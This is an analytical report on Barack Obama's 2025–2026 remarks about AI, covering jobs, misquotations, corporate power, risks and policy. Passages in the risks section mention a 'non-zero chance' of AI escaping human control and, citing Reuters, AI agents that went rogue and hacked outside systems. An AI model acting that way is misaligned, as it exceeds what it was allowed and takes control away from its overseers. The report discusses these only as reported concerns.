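# Barack Obama's remarks on rapid AI progress and social disruption, 2024–2025

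## When and where Obama spoke about AI, and what record survives

Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017 and has held no office since. He has since worked mainly on his memoirs and the Obama Foundation, which trains young leaders. In 2025 he had close to 130 million followers on X. That year he told general audiences, online and in on-stage conversations in the United States, Britain and Ireland, that artificial intelligence (AI) would change work and public life faster than they expected.

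Most of his remarks concern AI models, trained computer systems that produce text, code, images or decisions. ChatGPT is a product built on such models. Frontier companies are those that develop the most capable models of their time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Obama used a looser definition in a talk in Erie, Pennsylvania, where he described AGI as AI that "can do some things that humans can't do". Even a pocket calculator meets that definition. The transcript site The Singju Post published the talk in full. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task on its own after one instruction.

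White-collar work is office and professional work such as law, accounting, programming and administration. Economists call an occupation "exposed" when AI can do a large share of its tasks. Exposure may lead to displacement, where people lose jobs or employers hire less because a machine does work that people used to be paid to do. It may also lead to augmentation, where workers keep their jobs and get more done with the tool. Concentration of power means that a few companies, people or states control a technology and its effects on others. "Guardrails" is Obama's usual word for rules and technical limits meant to keep AI safe, and he seldom specifies them. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of something that did not happen.

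### Before 2025

Obama's interest in AI grew out of his interest in social media. In November 2023 he gave an interview to Decoder, a podcast of the technology site The Verge, and AIPressRoom reposted the transcript. He said he first had conversations about AI in 2015 and 2016, when he was still president and was watching social media change how people got information. He concluded from that period that private companies can produce something of great promise with unintended consequences, and that democracies should be more deliberate about the "rules of the road". In an earlier speech on disinformation, at Stanford University in April 2022, he spoke mainly about social media and described AI as one of the emerging technologies that could make the problem worse.

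Obama had already discussed work in the Decoder interview. Slashdot's summary, *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs*, took its headline from that part of the conversation. It also mentions his worry that government lacks the expertise to regulate AI, and that he urged people who have it to spend some time in public service. His concern about jobs therefore predates his 2025 talks by well over a year. What changed was the audience, since the earlier university speech on disinformation and technology podcast reach people who already follow the subject.

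Almost all of the public record of Obama's remarks on AI in 2024 and 2025 is from 2025. No substantial remarks from 2024 have come to light. Much of his public speaking that autumn was for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. In *What Obama didn’t say in Dublin spoke loudest*, Mick Clifford recalls a rally for 10,000 people in Philadelphia a week before the election. The Obama Foundation's Democracy Forum that year was about pluralism. At Hamilton College in April 2025, Obama told the audience that he had not spoken publicly for a while.

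### The occasions of 2025

Three of the 2025 talks survive in full transcripts. The transcription company Rev published the first, with time stamps, as *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College*, and The Singju Post published the Hartford and Erie talks without time stamps. A USA TODAY story by Swapna Venugopal Ramaswamy, *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* (2025), quotes Obama's posts on X. For London and Dublin, the evidence is press coverage such as Youth Journalism International's *Obama to London crowd* and RTÉ's *'Unacceptable' to ignore human crisis in Gaza*, which rarely quotes more than a phrase on AI.

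| Date (2025) | Occasion and interviewer | Audience | What led to the AI remarks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Hamilton College, Clinton, New York; Steven Tepper, the college's president | More than 5,000, many of them students | A direct question on how future leaders should adopt or resist new technologies such as AI, and how fast | Full transcript from Rev; edited television film |
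| 30 May | Posts on X; no interviewer | Nearly 130 million followers | His own choice, prompted by two news articles | Text quoted by Venugopal Ramaswamy |
| 17 June | The Connecticut Forum, Hartford; historian Heather Cox Richardson | A packed theater | A question about the country's biggest challenges | Full transcript from The Singju Post |
| 16 September | Jefferson Educational Society, Erie, Pennsylvania; journalist Steve Scully | Erie residents and visitors | A direct question on AI's possibilities and his concerns | Full transcript from The Singju Post |
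| 24 September | The O2, London; historian David Olusoga | Arena audience with tickets | Exact question unclear; the topic came up alongside social media | Press quotations, including those from Youth Journalism International |
| 26 September | 3Arena, Dublin; Fintan O'Toole, columnist at The Irish Times | 7,500, with tickets | A passing remark on social media | One phrase quoted by RTÉ |

AI took up a small part of these evenings. The Hamilton conversation ran for about 75 minutes. Tepper brought up AI 48 minutes in, and Obama's answer lasted nine and a half minutes, with a short break for a joke about whether he was himself a deepfake. Most of the rest was about democracy, polarization and the rule of law. Hamilton College's account also focuses on those subjects, with only two short paragraphs on AI out of well over a dozen.

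WCNY, a local public television station, also made a film, *Who Are We?*. At 57 minutes, it is shorter than the talk, even though it adds commentary and archive recordings of earlier presidents. WCNY cut material within Obama's answers as well as between them. For example, the film removes a long passage about negotiating with China and India over climate from his reply on political division, and joins the remaining parts as if he had said them one after the other. Anyone who wants to know what he said in sequence needs Rev's text.

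The posts on X are the only written statement of the six, and the only one entirely about AI. Obama shared Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which is built around an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He also shared a New York Times article on recent graduates who were struggling to find work. Obama wrote that the articles described the "rapidly accelerating impact" AI would have on jobs and the economy, and he called for public discussion. He gave no numbers. The Axios article includes Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but Obama's sharing of the article is weak evidence that he agrees with it.

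In Hartford, Obama brought up AI without being asked about it. Richardson had asked where the country faced its greatest challenges, and Obama discussed globalization, inequality, smartphones and migration before turning to AI. His remarks on it were under a hundred words long. He later mentioned it once more, in a list of problems that people can only solve together. *'I'm still the hope guy'*, the report on the event by the local public broadcaster, Connecticut Public, does not mention AI.

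The Erie transcript is the most detailed source. Scully asked Obama directly about AI, and his answer runs to more than a thousand words, the longest in the three transcripts. It came late in the evening, just before a round of quick questions on other topics. Obama said he had been spending a lot of time thinking about AI and talking to people who develop it.

That remark affects how much we can rely on his exact wording. He was answering questions on stage without a prepared text, and some of his figures are plainly rough. But the Hamilton and Erie answers, given five months apart, both begin with how recently smartphones arrived and with Obama as the "first digital president", and both separate the most skilled workers, who gain from AI tools, from the rest. Points he repeated in nearly the same form are probably settled views, which may not be true of a number he used only once.

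The London and Dublin appearances were commercial events, which the promoter announced in DEAG's *In Conversation with David Olusoga (London) & Fintan O’Toole (Dublin)* (2025). The Dublin interview lasted 90 minutes, but RTÉ's report includes only one remark about AI, that the technology was about to "turbo-charge" the difficulty of telling true from false on social media. Clifford's column on the same evening includes no remarks about AI.

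The London coverage has more on AI but is harder to use. Youth Journalism International's reporter wrote that Obama "rejected" visions of people bowing down to robot masters. Eight days earlier in Erie, he had used the same image and said the chance of it was "non-zero", though he thought it unlikely. He may have become more certain in that time, but it is more likely that the reporter left out his qualifications. There is no way to check without a transcript.

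### Misquotations

Obama's most repeated sentence on AI comes from Hamilton, where he said that the advanced models then available to companies could "code better than, let's call it 60, 70% of coders". He was ranking the models against human coders by skill. On his estimate, a model would be better than 60 or 70 of every hundred coders and worse than the other 30 or 40.

The Indian news site LatestLY ran a headline that AI could already code 60 to 70 percent better than programmers, and another version in circulation had it 60 to 70 percent better than humans. Both versions put AI ahead of programmers in general by that margin, whereas Obama said it could code better than 60 to 70 percent of coders. His next point, that the best coders would use these tools to augment what they already do, fits his original wording much better, since it leaves some coders ahead of AI. Black Enterprise printed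 that wording nearly word for word.

LatestLY's article has a second error that matters more for Obama's argument. It reports him as saying that factory and blue-collar workers must look for other jobs to feed their families. In Rev's transcript, he says that "everybody now, not just blue collar workers" may have to work out where to find a job and an income. The article also embeds a post on X from 20 April 2025 that gets the ranking right but puts a tidied-up paraphrase of his words in quotation marks.

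Even Hamilton College, which hosted Obama, shortened a quotation from him without an ellipsis to mark the cut. It quotes him as telling students, "I would argue right now, you are better off with a liberal arts education". In the transcript, the middle of that sentence includes the condition that this applies unless you are among the top 1 percent in understanding how to code.

In the milder Hartford case, a headline gave Obama's view of AI as "not hype", but he actually said the AI revolution is "not made up, it's not overhyped". A technology can get plenty of hype without being overhyped if it lives up to it. The headline's phrase is close enough as a summary, but it is not a quotation.

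The transcripts have faults too. The Singju Post added section headings, such as "The Coming AI Revolution", and the Hartford text has "on the COVID" where Obama evidently said "on the cover". The Erie text has a punctuation error in his argument about jobs. After he describes towns that lost their steel plants, it ends a sentence at "We know what that feels like" and starts the next with "When it comes to blue collar work", though that sentence goes on to predict disruption to white-collar work. The full stop almost certainly belongs after "blue collar work". He must have meant that the audience knows what this feels like in blue-collar work, and that AI could do something similar to white-collar work.

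### Later remarks

The text of later remarks comes mostly from Obama's own side. The Obama Foundation's undated article *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* quotes and paraphrases his answers to two participants in its leadership programs. One participant belonged to the 2025–2026 group, so the exchange probably took place in 2026.

In September 2026 Obama spoke about AI at an event with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a transcript that Obama's office released. The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it’s too late* (2026), citing The New York Times, adds that the event was a private fundraiser and that the transcript was only partial, so his office chose which passages the public could read.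 The 2025 transcripts came from outside publishers, and the one from Erie even includes his replies to a heckler.

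## What he said about the speed of AI and the future of work

Obama gave his fullest argument about AI and work at Hamilton College in April 2025. He began with the smartphone, moved on to computer programming and then the other professions, and ended with how people would support themselves and find purpose if there were much less paid work. Later that year he added evidence and examples, but he never repeated the whole argument.

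### The argument at Hamilton College

Obama began his answer to Tepper by saying that the change was already happening but that the audience hadn't "quite noticed it yet". He used his daughters as an example of how quickly a technology becomes ordinary. They were in their twenties and had gotten their first phones at about 14 and 11, yet to the students in the hall smartphones seemed to have always existed. He said AI would be "more impactful" and would come faster.

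His reason was that AI has potential uses "across the board", whereas smartphones changed communication and information. He saw AI as part of a long trend toward automation, which had mostly involved factory processes and robot arms, and said that AI models could now do what people had considered high-level intellectual work. This breadth is a good reason to expect a larger effect but a weaker reason to expect a faster one, because a technology with many uses can still take decades to spread. At Hamilton he gave no separate reason for the speed.

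Obama cited coding as evidence, estimating that AI could outdo 60 to 70 percent of coders. He specified that he did not mean the retail version of ChatGPT. Coding had seemed a safe occupation because it paid very well and, until recently, had been a "seller's market" in Silicon Valley, where employers competed for programmers. "A lot of that work is going to go away," he said, according to Rev's transcript. He said the best coders would use the tools to augment their work, but for routine tasks companies "just won't need a coder".

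How a model ranks against programmers in skill doesn't determine how many jobs will be lost. An employer can replace a programmer with a model only if it does enough of the job at a lower cost, and cheaper software may lead companies to order more of it. Obama didn't discuss either point.

He then said the pattern would "duplicate itself across professions", naming law firms and accounting, and would be just as disruptive as the earlier changes in factories, steel mills and textiles. This is the biggest leap in his argument, and he offered no evidence from law or accounting to support it. Success at coding is only partial evidence about law, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until a dispute years later.

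Later in the evening, in an answer about his foundation, he explained what he thought had gone wrong for factory workers. Globalization brought them cheap flat-screen televisions and a booming stock market, he said, but those who were laid off got too little help. He blamed American policy for that, not globalization itself. He didn't mention AI in that answer, but it suggests that his comparison with steel and textiles is about how the country treats people who lose their jobs, as well as how many lose them.

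Obama advised students that a liberal arts education was the better choice for anyone outside the top 1 percent at coding. He said AI models can't yet tell stories as well as people do, show compassion, inspire a child or build a team around a common mission, and he didn't expect them to. He said there would be "more need for that than ever".

That advice depends on his hedged guess about the limits of AI and his unhedged forecast of demand for human skills. Even if he is right about both, a liberal arts degree may not offer much protection. Many liberal arts graduates go into law and office work, which he had just described as exposed. Much of the work that most needs compassion, such as teaching and care, pays far less than programming. However, he said only that students would be "better off" with such an education, not that it would guarantee them a job.

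Obama said that disruption on this scale would "require us to reorganize our societies", perhaps in five years, perhaps in ten. He thought every kind of worker might have to search for jobs and income, and society would also have to decide how to share what it produced and what was fair. He assumed there would be plenty to share, since "we're producing a lot of stuff", so he foresaw a problem of distribution rather than scarcity.

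Obama's last question was about purpose. He said work gives life "shape and direction, and a sense that we matter". A government could in principle replace lost wages with payments, but not the purpose that work provides. He expected the rebuilding to be contentious and "a lot of work", and he didn't say how it should be done.

### The posts of 30 May and the articles he shared

Eight weeks later, Obama wrote about the subject on X. *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* quotes him as writing that people were "understandably focused on the daily chaos in Washington" and that it was time to discuss how to "maximize the benefits and limit the harms" of AI. The two articles he linked to provided the detail.

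In the Axios interview, Amodei warned that the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs could push American unemployment, then a little over 4 percent, to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He described a future he considered quite possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job. Obama's question at Hamilton about sharing a large output closely fits that future.

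According to the article, companies might first stop creating new positions, then stop refilling vacant ones, and finally replace workers with AI agents. Young people would feel this first, because companies can cut hiring without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's research at the time found that people used AI models mainly for augmentation, but Amodei expected use to shift toward automation, perhaps within a couple of years or less. At Hamilton, Obama said that AI would augment the best workers and replace routine work, whereas Amodei thought augmentation might be only a temporary stage for everyone.

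Axios also presented the counterargument that earlier technologies destroyed many jobs but created more over time. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. Axios responded that AI could arrive faster and reach more occupations, as Obama had also claimed at Hamilton. It listed layoffs as early signs, with Microsoft cutting 6,000 workers, Walmart 1,500 and the security company CrowdStrike 500. These are weaker support, because CrowdStrike's is the only company statement quoted in the article that cites AI as a factor.

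The other article was the New York Times' "For Some Recent Graduates, the A.I. Job Apocalypse May Already Be Here". It reported that unemployment among recent graduates was heavily concentrated in technical fields such as finance and computer science, where AI had made faster gains. Unlike Amodei's forecast, it described unemployment that already existed. The overlap suggests that AI may have contributed to the unemployment, but doesn't show that it did.

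Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term, told Axios in the Amodei article that administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30 were "going to be eviscerated", and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* reported that he repeated the warning on his podcast that week, predicting "mass unemployment" among young entry-level workers unless the country got ahead of the problem.

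Others on the right had different views. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk wrote that people who work with their hands would "likely be spared", and that the losses would fall on elites who had been smug about their own security. Vice President JD Vance had said in February that AI would make workers more productive and that they should therefore earn higher wages. Obama shared Bannon's worry about office jobs, but unlike Kirk he didn't treat professionals' losses as deserved, and at Hamilton he had not exempted any group of workers.

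### Hartford and Erie

In Hartford on 17 June, Obama presented AI as the latest stage of a longer economic change. He said globalization and technology had produced a "winner take all economy", in which people with skills, education or capital could use these advantages to do even better while others became "redundant and marginalized". In his account, this happened first in manufacturing, in the 1970s and 1980s, and then in retail, as Walmart spread and later had to compete with Amazon. He said these changes were accelerating and people weren't talking enough about AI, which would reach their neighborhoods "faster than you think".

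That history helps explain the distinction he drew at Hamilton between the best coders and routine coding. If AI multiplies what highly skilled people can do, it widens an existing gap.

Obama then said that AI was neither made up nor overhyped. He may have had Amodei's critics in mind, since Amodei had acknowledged being accused of hype in the interview Obama shared 18 days earlier. Obama mentioned talking backstage to people from local businesses and, according to The Singju Post's transcript, continued, "I guarantee you you're going to start seeing shifts in white collar work". "Guarantee" was the strongest verb he used on the subject that year, but he guaranteed very little, because "shifts" could mean dismissals, slower hiring or the same people working with new tools, and he gave no date or number that could prove him wrong.

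Three months later, in Erie, Obama said AI would be more disruptive than social media or the Internet. He described asking an unnamed employee of a frontier AI company what the technology could be compared to. The employee replied that he had discussed this with a group of the company's engineers, and the best analogy they found was electricity.

Obama then pointed out that the analogy fails on speed, since electricity entered people's lives over several generations, while AI was coming "over the next few years". This matters to his argument because slow change gives people time to train for other work and lets many older workers keep their jobs until they retire. He did not explain why AI would spread so much faster.

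Erie suited the comparison with factory work because it had lost much of its manufacturing, and Obama recalled his early work as a community organizer in Chicago neighborhoods that steel plants had left. He now also had evidence from white-collar work, where new college graduates were having "tougher times finding employment", although the economy looked healthy on the surface and graduates had usually suffered less than others from its ups and downs. This suggests that an ordinary downturn can't explain their trouble, and he thought AI was at least part of the cause. He hadn't made this point at Hamilton or in Hartford. It closely matches the New York Times article he shared in May, which may be his source.

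His new example was radiology, the interpretation of X-rays and other medical scans. He said it takes long training, but the work is "basically reading patterns", which AI does very well. He said AI would challenge the discipline but did not predict its end. His description omits that radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out some procedures. AI that reads scans well could replace radiologists or let each of them read more scans.

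Obama's predictions about who would lose work also became harsher. At Hamilton, he said the best coders would keep working while routine tasks would be automated. In Erie, he said "the very best of the best" would become more effective, while "the average person in those occupations" would face replacement. Workers can lose routine tasks and stay employed, since those tasks are only part of most jobs, but replacing average workers may eliminate most of the jobs in an occupation.

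### Predictions, secondhand reports and observations

Obama seldom said which views were his own and which he had heard from others. In his 2025 remarks on work and the speed of AI, he clearly attributed only the electricity analogy to an AI developer. He gave no source for his estimate about coders. He may well have heard it from someone in the industry, because he carefully separated the models sold to companies from the ones the public used, but that is a guess.

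He could speak from experience about the arrival of smartphones during his presidency and about the Chicago neighborhoods that had lost their steel plants, but both examples concern earlier technologies and losses. The only current labor-market fact he used was that graduates were having difficulty finding jobs, which he called "some evidence".

His other remarks were predictions, and he was more confident about the general ones than the specific ones. In Erie he said that economic disruption was "certainly going to happen" but admitted that nobody knew exactly how, which makes this prediction harder to test. He was more cautious there about white-collar work, saying that AI "can potentially" do to it what had happened to blue-collar work, although at Hamilton he had said that AI "will be just as disruptive".

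### Colgate University, September 2026

Obama returned to the subject a year later at Colgate University in central New York. The university had announced a conversation on leadership, public service and citizenship for 18 September 2026, during its Family Weekend, and the announcement did not mention AI. No recording or transcript of the event has surfaced. The most detailed account is Stenlund's (2026) Swedish article *Obama varnar för AI:s jobbslakt*, published by the business site Realtid. It draws on an article by the American personal finance site Moneywise, so it gives Obama's words second-hand and in translation.

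At Hamilton, Obama had based his argument about law firms on what AI models could do, but now he based it on what they cost. He said that AI is expensive for a law firm, and that the reason to invest in it is that the firm can then do without certain staff. The Swedish word for these staff is "medarbetarna" (the employees), which may stand for "associates", the American term for a firm's junior lawyers. Associates do much of the research, document review and drafting, often for high pay.

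Cost is a useful addition because it gives employers a motive to cut jobs as well as the means. But a firm might also buy AI to take on more clients with the same staff. Stenlund cites an estimate by the Conference Board, a business research group, that 60 to 70 percent of knowledge work jobs could involve working alongside AI within three years. That estimate is consistent with AI helping many workers rather than replacing them.

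Obama also estimated that, less than a year earlier, about 90 percent of what AI models learned had come from people and 5 to 10 percent from the models themselves. He said the split had since moved close to 50/50, possibly in under six months. Stenlund adds that the shares could eventually reverse, to 90 percent from machines and 10 percent from people, but doesn't make clear whether that projection is Obama's.

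The general idea is sound. Developers first train a model on text that people have written. They can then let it attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the attempts that succeed, without anyone supplying worked solutions. This also gives Obama a reason why AI would improve quickly, which his earlier talks lacked. Progress would depend less on how much teaching people can provide.

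Stenlund cites only Obama for the percentages, and no known published measurement supports either the 90/10 or the 50/50 split. It is also unclear what the percentages measure. They could refer to the share of training material that models generate, the share of computing power that developers spend on trial and error, or the share of a model's ability that results from that trial and error, and these could be very different numbers. People also still choose most of the problems and decide what counts as success, and it is hard to say which side of Obama's split that work belongs on.

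## What he said about power, safety, truth and policy

### The "five companies"

In Erie, Obama made his clearest statement about concentration of power near the end of his answer on AI. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said we have never seen "essentially five companies, plus a handful of companies in China" develop technology this powerful, and that they will determine "all of our fates in a lot of ways". He didn't name the five. He complained that the public was having no conversation about whether there should be guardrails on how these companies develop the technology.

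Obama described the employee who had compared AI to electricity as a thoughtful person with "real human values", but added that not everyone developing AI seemed as focused on those values. He didn't accuse the companies of bad intentions.

In Hartford three months earlier, Obama had said that digital connectivity can be captured by authoritarian states and by "wealthy economic interests". He was talking about smartphones and the internet, not AI companies, but his account of social media, also in The Singju Post's transcript, helps explain why he would worry about AI companies too. He said the platforms had first tried to put out good information quickly. Then they began to sell ads, which made attention their priority, and they found that anger, resentment and conspiracy theories held it well. On this account, a few companies changed public life by changing how they made money, and voters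 had no say in it.

Figures from late 2026 support part of the claim about five companies. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which includes data centers, equipment, energy, long leases and some unrelated items. Hardly anyone else can spend on that scale. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop some of the most capable models, aren't among those five, so Obama's number is better read as "very few" than as an exact count.

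Downloadable models are evidence against the claim. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter a downloadable model, and its developer can't take it back. The leading companies may therefore have only a few months before others can offer models as capable as their newest public ones. However, Obama's count included Chinese companies, and very few organizations can train a model like Kimi. His claim holds up well for who develops the most capable models, but less well for who controls their use.

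### Risks and benefits

In Erie, Obama went through AI's risks roughly from least to most likely. He began with the "non-zero chance" of robot masters, which he called a "science fiction risk". He advised making sure "we know how to turn off the switch", and mentioned HAL, the computer that goes haywire in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Obama thought it more likely that people would use AI as a weapon. A rogue state or terrorist group might ask it for a new strain of smallpox to release in a major city, or for a way to break into critical infrastructure and bring down air traffic control. He considered economic disruption certain. He was "almost certain" that AI would also make it harder to tell what is true, because people would have to doubt what they see as well as what they read. He added that people could use fakes to divide countries.

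Obama ranked these outcomes by likelihood and didn't compare how bad they would be. An unlikely catastrophe may deserve more effort than a certain but milder harm. "Non-zero" could also mean anything from one chance in ten to one in a billion.

Keeping an off switch may be difficult too. A company can shut down a model that runs only in its own data centers, but nobody can switch off every copy of a model that people have downloaded. Downloadable models limit the power of the leading companies, but they also make it easier for a terrorist group to get a capable system. Obama worried about both corporate power and terrorist use, but never said how he would weigh one against the other.

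Events in 2026 also made his distinction between loss of control and weaponization less clear. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) links fears of human extinction in September 2026 to cases in which AI agents had gone rogue and hacked outside systems. Such an agent can threaten infrastructure without a terrorist directing it. This is far less extreme than robot masters, but it is still a loss of control, which Obama had discussed in Erie only as science fiction.

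Before discussing the risks, Obama said AI could speed up discovery and innovation to unprecedented levels. If companies develop AGI in the next five to ten years, he said, it could bring a cure for cancer, nuclear fusion and carbon-free energy. He expected these benefits from the most powerful models, which are probably also the most useful to someone designing a weapon. He thought it was possible to get the benefits while guarding against "some of these risks".

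### London

Eight days later in London, Obama answered a question about whether people are ready for the changes AI will bring. The Independent's *Obama slams Trump’s ‘violence against the truth’ after Tylenol claims* quotes him as again saying there was a "non-zero possibility" of robot masters, which confirms that Youth Journalism International's reporter left out his qualification. He was more optimistic about AI's benefits than he had been in Erie, and was now "fairly confident" that AGI would help find a cure for cancer.

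He also said AI was being militarized and could become "a system of surveillance and oppression" on a scale nobody had seen before. That same evening he warned of "creeping authoritarian tendencies" in countries that hold elections. In his Erie answer, he had worried about rogue states and terrorists but had not mentioned surveillance, which any government can use against its own citizens, including an elected one. Rules that only restrain companies would not prevent this concentration of power in the state.

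*Violence against the truth* (Bloom, 2025) quotes Obama on surveillance in nearly the same words, which makes the quotation fairly reliable. It also quotes him as saying "Pandora's box is opened" and that "we're going to have to rearrange the social safety net", the public programs that support people who lose their income. Obama complained that "we're not even having that conversation".

The safety-net remark is harder to trace. Bloom's report survives as a repost on a personal blog that doesn't name the original publisher. The publisher was probably Politico, because The Daily Beast's story on the evening credits Politico and uses several of the same quotations about Tylenol, some of which are not in The Independent. No second report of the safety-net remark has turned up, and Bloom's quotation of it has an ellipsis in the middle. Even so, the remark fits what Obama had said at Hamilton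 about reorganizing society.

### Why he thought AI policy depends on trust

When Richardson asked in Hartford about the country's biggest challenges, Obama concluded that the biggest was the weakness of democracy, social cohesion and trust. He said the country needed all three more than ever, and that they were probably as weak as at any time in his life. He gave no evidence for that comparison.

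He reasoned that most problems are "not simply technical problems" and persist because people fail to cooperate. He said we could cut emissions by 30 percent with existing technology if we were organized, and that we already know how to teach children, but organizing school boards and finding the money is hard. He said dealing with AI "in a smart way" would also have to start with people's ability to work together.

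AI makes this harder in two ways. Obama said that economic and cultural disruption had already weakened trust by leaving people feeling that nothing under their feet was solid, and that AI would bring more disruption, faster. AI would also make it harder for people to agree on facts. He pointed to the side table on stage and said that people can argue about its design, but not if one of them insists it is a lawnmower. If he is right, AI will weaken some of the trust that a country needs to deal with it.

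In Erie he also suggested that arguments about basic norms were taking attention away from AI. He said Americans shouldn't have to debate whether to politicize the military, and should be debating what to do about economic disruption.

The argument works better for climate and schools, where Obama thought people already knew what to do, than for AI. There is no agreed answer to large-scale displacement, and controlling very capable AI is still partly a technical problem, so a country with plenty of trust could get both wrong. Trust also takes a long time to rebuild, but he expected AI to arrive over the next few years.

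He may have given a partial answer to the timing problem at the end of the Hartford evening, when he said that people come to trust each other by working on something together, even if they disagree about much else. AI could be a good subject for that, since Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) quotes The New York Times as calling anxiety about AI a rare issue on which many Republican and Democratic voters agree.

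### What he asked for in 2025

Most of Obama's requests in 2025 were for discussion and preparation:

- a public conversation about AI, which he called for in his posts of 30 May and again in Erie
- guardrails on how companies develop AI, which he raised in Erie as a question that the public should be discussing
- more attention from elected officials, and from national security teams in the case of weapons
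- education that helps adults and children tell fact from opinion and true from false
- preparation for job losses, including changes to the safety net

He didn't say what the guardrails should require, who should enforce them or what should happen to a company that ignored them. He also didn't say how much support a new safety net should give people or who should pay for it. In Hartford he did call for government regulation of social media. He wanted limits, consistent with the First Amendment, on business models that promote the most hateful or polarizing voices.

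Other Democrats were more specific in the week he spoke in Erie. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona for an AI Horizon Fund, a trust fund that technology companies would pay for. Representative Ro Khanna of California said that workers should share in the profits if AI makes them more productive.

That year, Congress also considered banning states from regulating AI. According to Senator Markey's office, the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in the summer. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was urging his party to block a second, Trump-backed attempt to put the ban in the annual defense bill. According to an opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Trump signed an executive order in December threatening states that enact AI safety laws.

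Obama spoke in Hartford before the Senate vote and in Erie after it, and didn't mention the ban either time. No public statement from him about it is known. His support for guardrails doesn't show whether he opposed the ban, since someone could want strong federal rules and still object to fifty sets of state ones.

### More specific requests in 2026

Obama's two conversations with young leaders, held a week apart, came before his September remarks to Democrats, since the Obama Foundation's article about them was online by 28 August 2026.

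Oyungoo Enkhbold, who founded a free online AI course for people in Mongolia and Central Asia, asked how democratic leaders could use AI without turning it against their own citizens. Obama replied that AI is very expensive to develop and that private companies control it, whereas government had helped pay for earlier technological revolutions, including the internet. He seems to have meant that public money once gave the public some influence, and that regulation would now have to provide it. He wanted a "public regulatory structure" that would steer AI toward broad benefits and away from harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. The article doesn't quote an answer to the part of her question about governments using AI against citizens.

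In the second conversation, he told a group of European leaders that he had "not yet seen" an effective regulatory framework. He urged them to organize across borders around a few issues the public would care about: job displacement, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarking. A watermark is a signal, often invisible, that a developer builds into AI-made content so software can recognize it later.

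This was his most specific list so far, although he didn't say what the safeguards for agents should be. They could include limits on which systems an agent may enter, or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Watermarking is a clearer proposal, but people can alter downloadable models to leave out the watermark, so a video without one may still be fake.

Obama said the most important task was to educate the public. He thought people already suspected that AI might take their jobs, worsen social media and change how their children learn, but "nobody's structuring the conversation in a trustworthy way". Jenny Romano, who runs a company in Portugal that builds tools for checking where information comes from, recalled him warning that advocates lose support when they sound condescending.

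On 10 September 2026, Obama spoke with Jeffries at a private fundraiser in Manhattan. Reuters quotes him as saying AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". He urged Jeffries to have Democrats "put together a framework for a very public conversation" once Jeffries became speaker of the House. He also wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to make AI a central issue and have a clear plan for safety and the economy.

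In a further part of the transcript, published by Raw Story, Obama suggested that Democrats present one plan for safety and another for making sure that "our kids are not corrupted by this". He also told them to think "in very concrete ways" about what to do if many more people can't find full-time work, but added that he was not a "doomer" (someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe).

In Hartford he had played down the importance of plans, saying that the problem was usually how people cooperate and not whether they have "a 10 point plan". He was now asking for a plan and was more specific about who should act and when, but he still left its contents to others.

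Obama had also offered to be a sounding board for AI executives and had spoken with both Amodei and Altman, according to *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on The New York Times. These contacts may make him better informed than most politicians, but they also mean that some of his information comes from people with a large financial interest in how AI is regulated.

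Democrats had no shared position on AI when Obama made his appeal. A month earlier, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) had called the party's lack of a vision for AI a failure of leadership, while admitting that parties don't normally write new platforms for midterm elections. House Democrats had at least formed a commission on AI in December 2025, with Rep. Ted Lieu as one of its three leaders, according to an article from his office (2026).

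Jeffries agreed with Obama that strong action on AI was necessary, and he soon had the chance to take it. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November and nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11. It also describes an AI program, built by a member of his staff, that in September recommended hearings on AI "rather than a bill". The program also suggested that he avoid repeating a former Anthropic researcher's warnings because of the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he didn't know about the program and never used its material. Obama's request for a public conversation commits people to very little, since hearings without a bill would satisfy it.

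### Trump's and Sargent's arguments

Trump gave the main argument against slowing AI down on 13 September, three days after the fundraiser. A reporter had asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, since Amodei had called for a slower pace the day before. According to Fortune, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but didn't describe any, and blamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen".

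Obama had already said in Erie that the United States could still win the race with China to develop the most powerful models, and could do it in a way "consistent with public input and public values". He didn't explain how. Whether he is right depends on the guardrails. Public hearings, better schooling in how to judge sources and a stronger safety net need not delay a model. A long mandatory safety test could delay one, and American companies don't have much time to spare if Raschka's estimate of three months is about right. But a company can keep developing its next model while outsiders test the current one.

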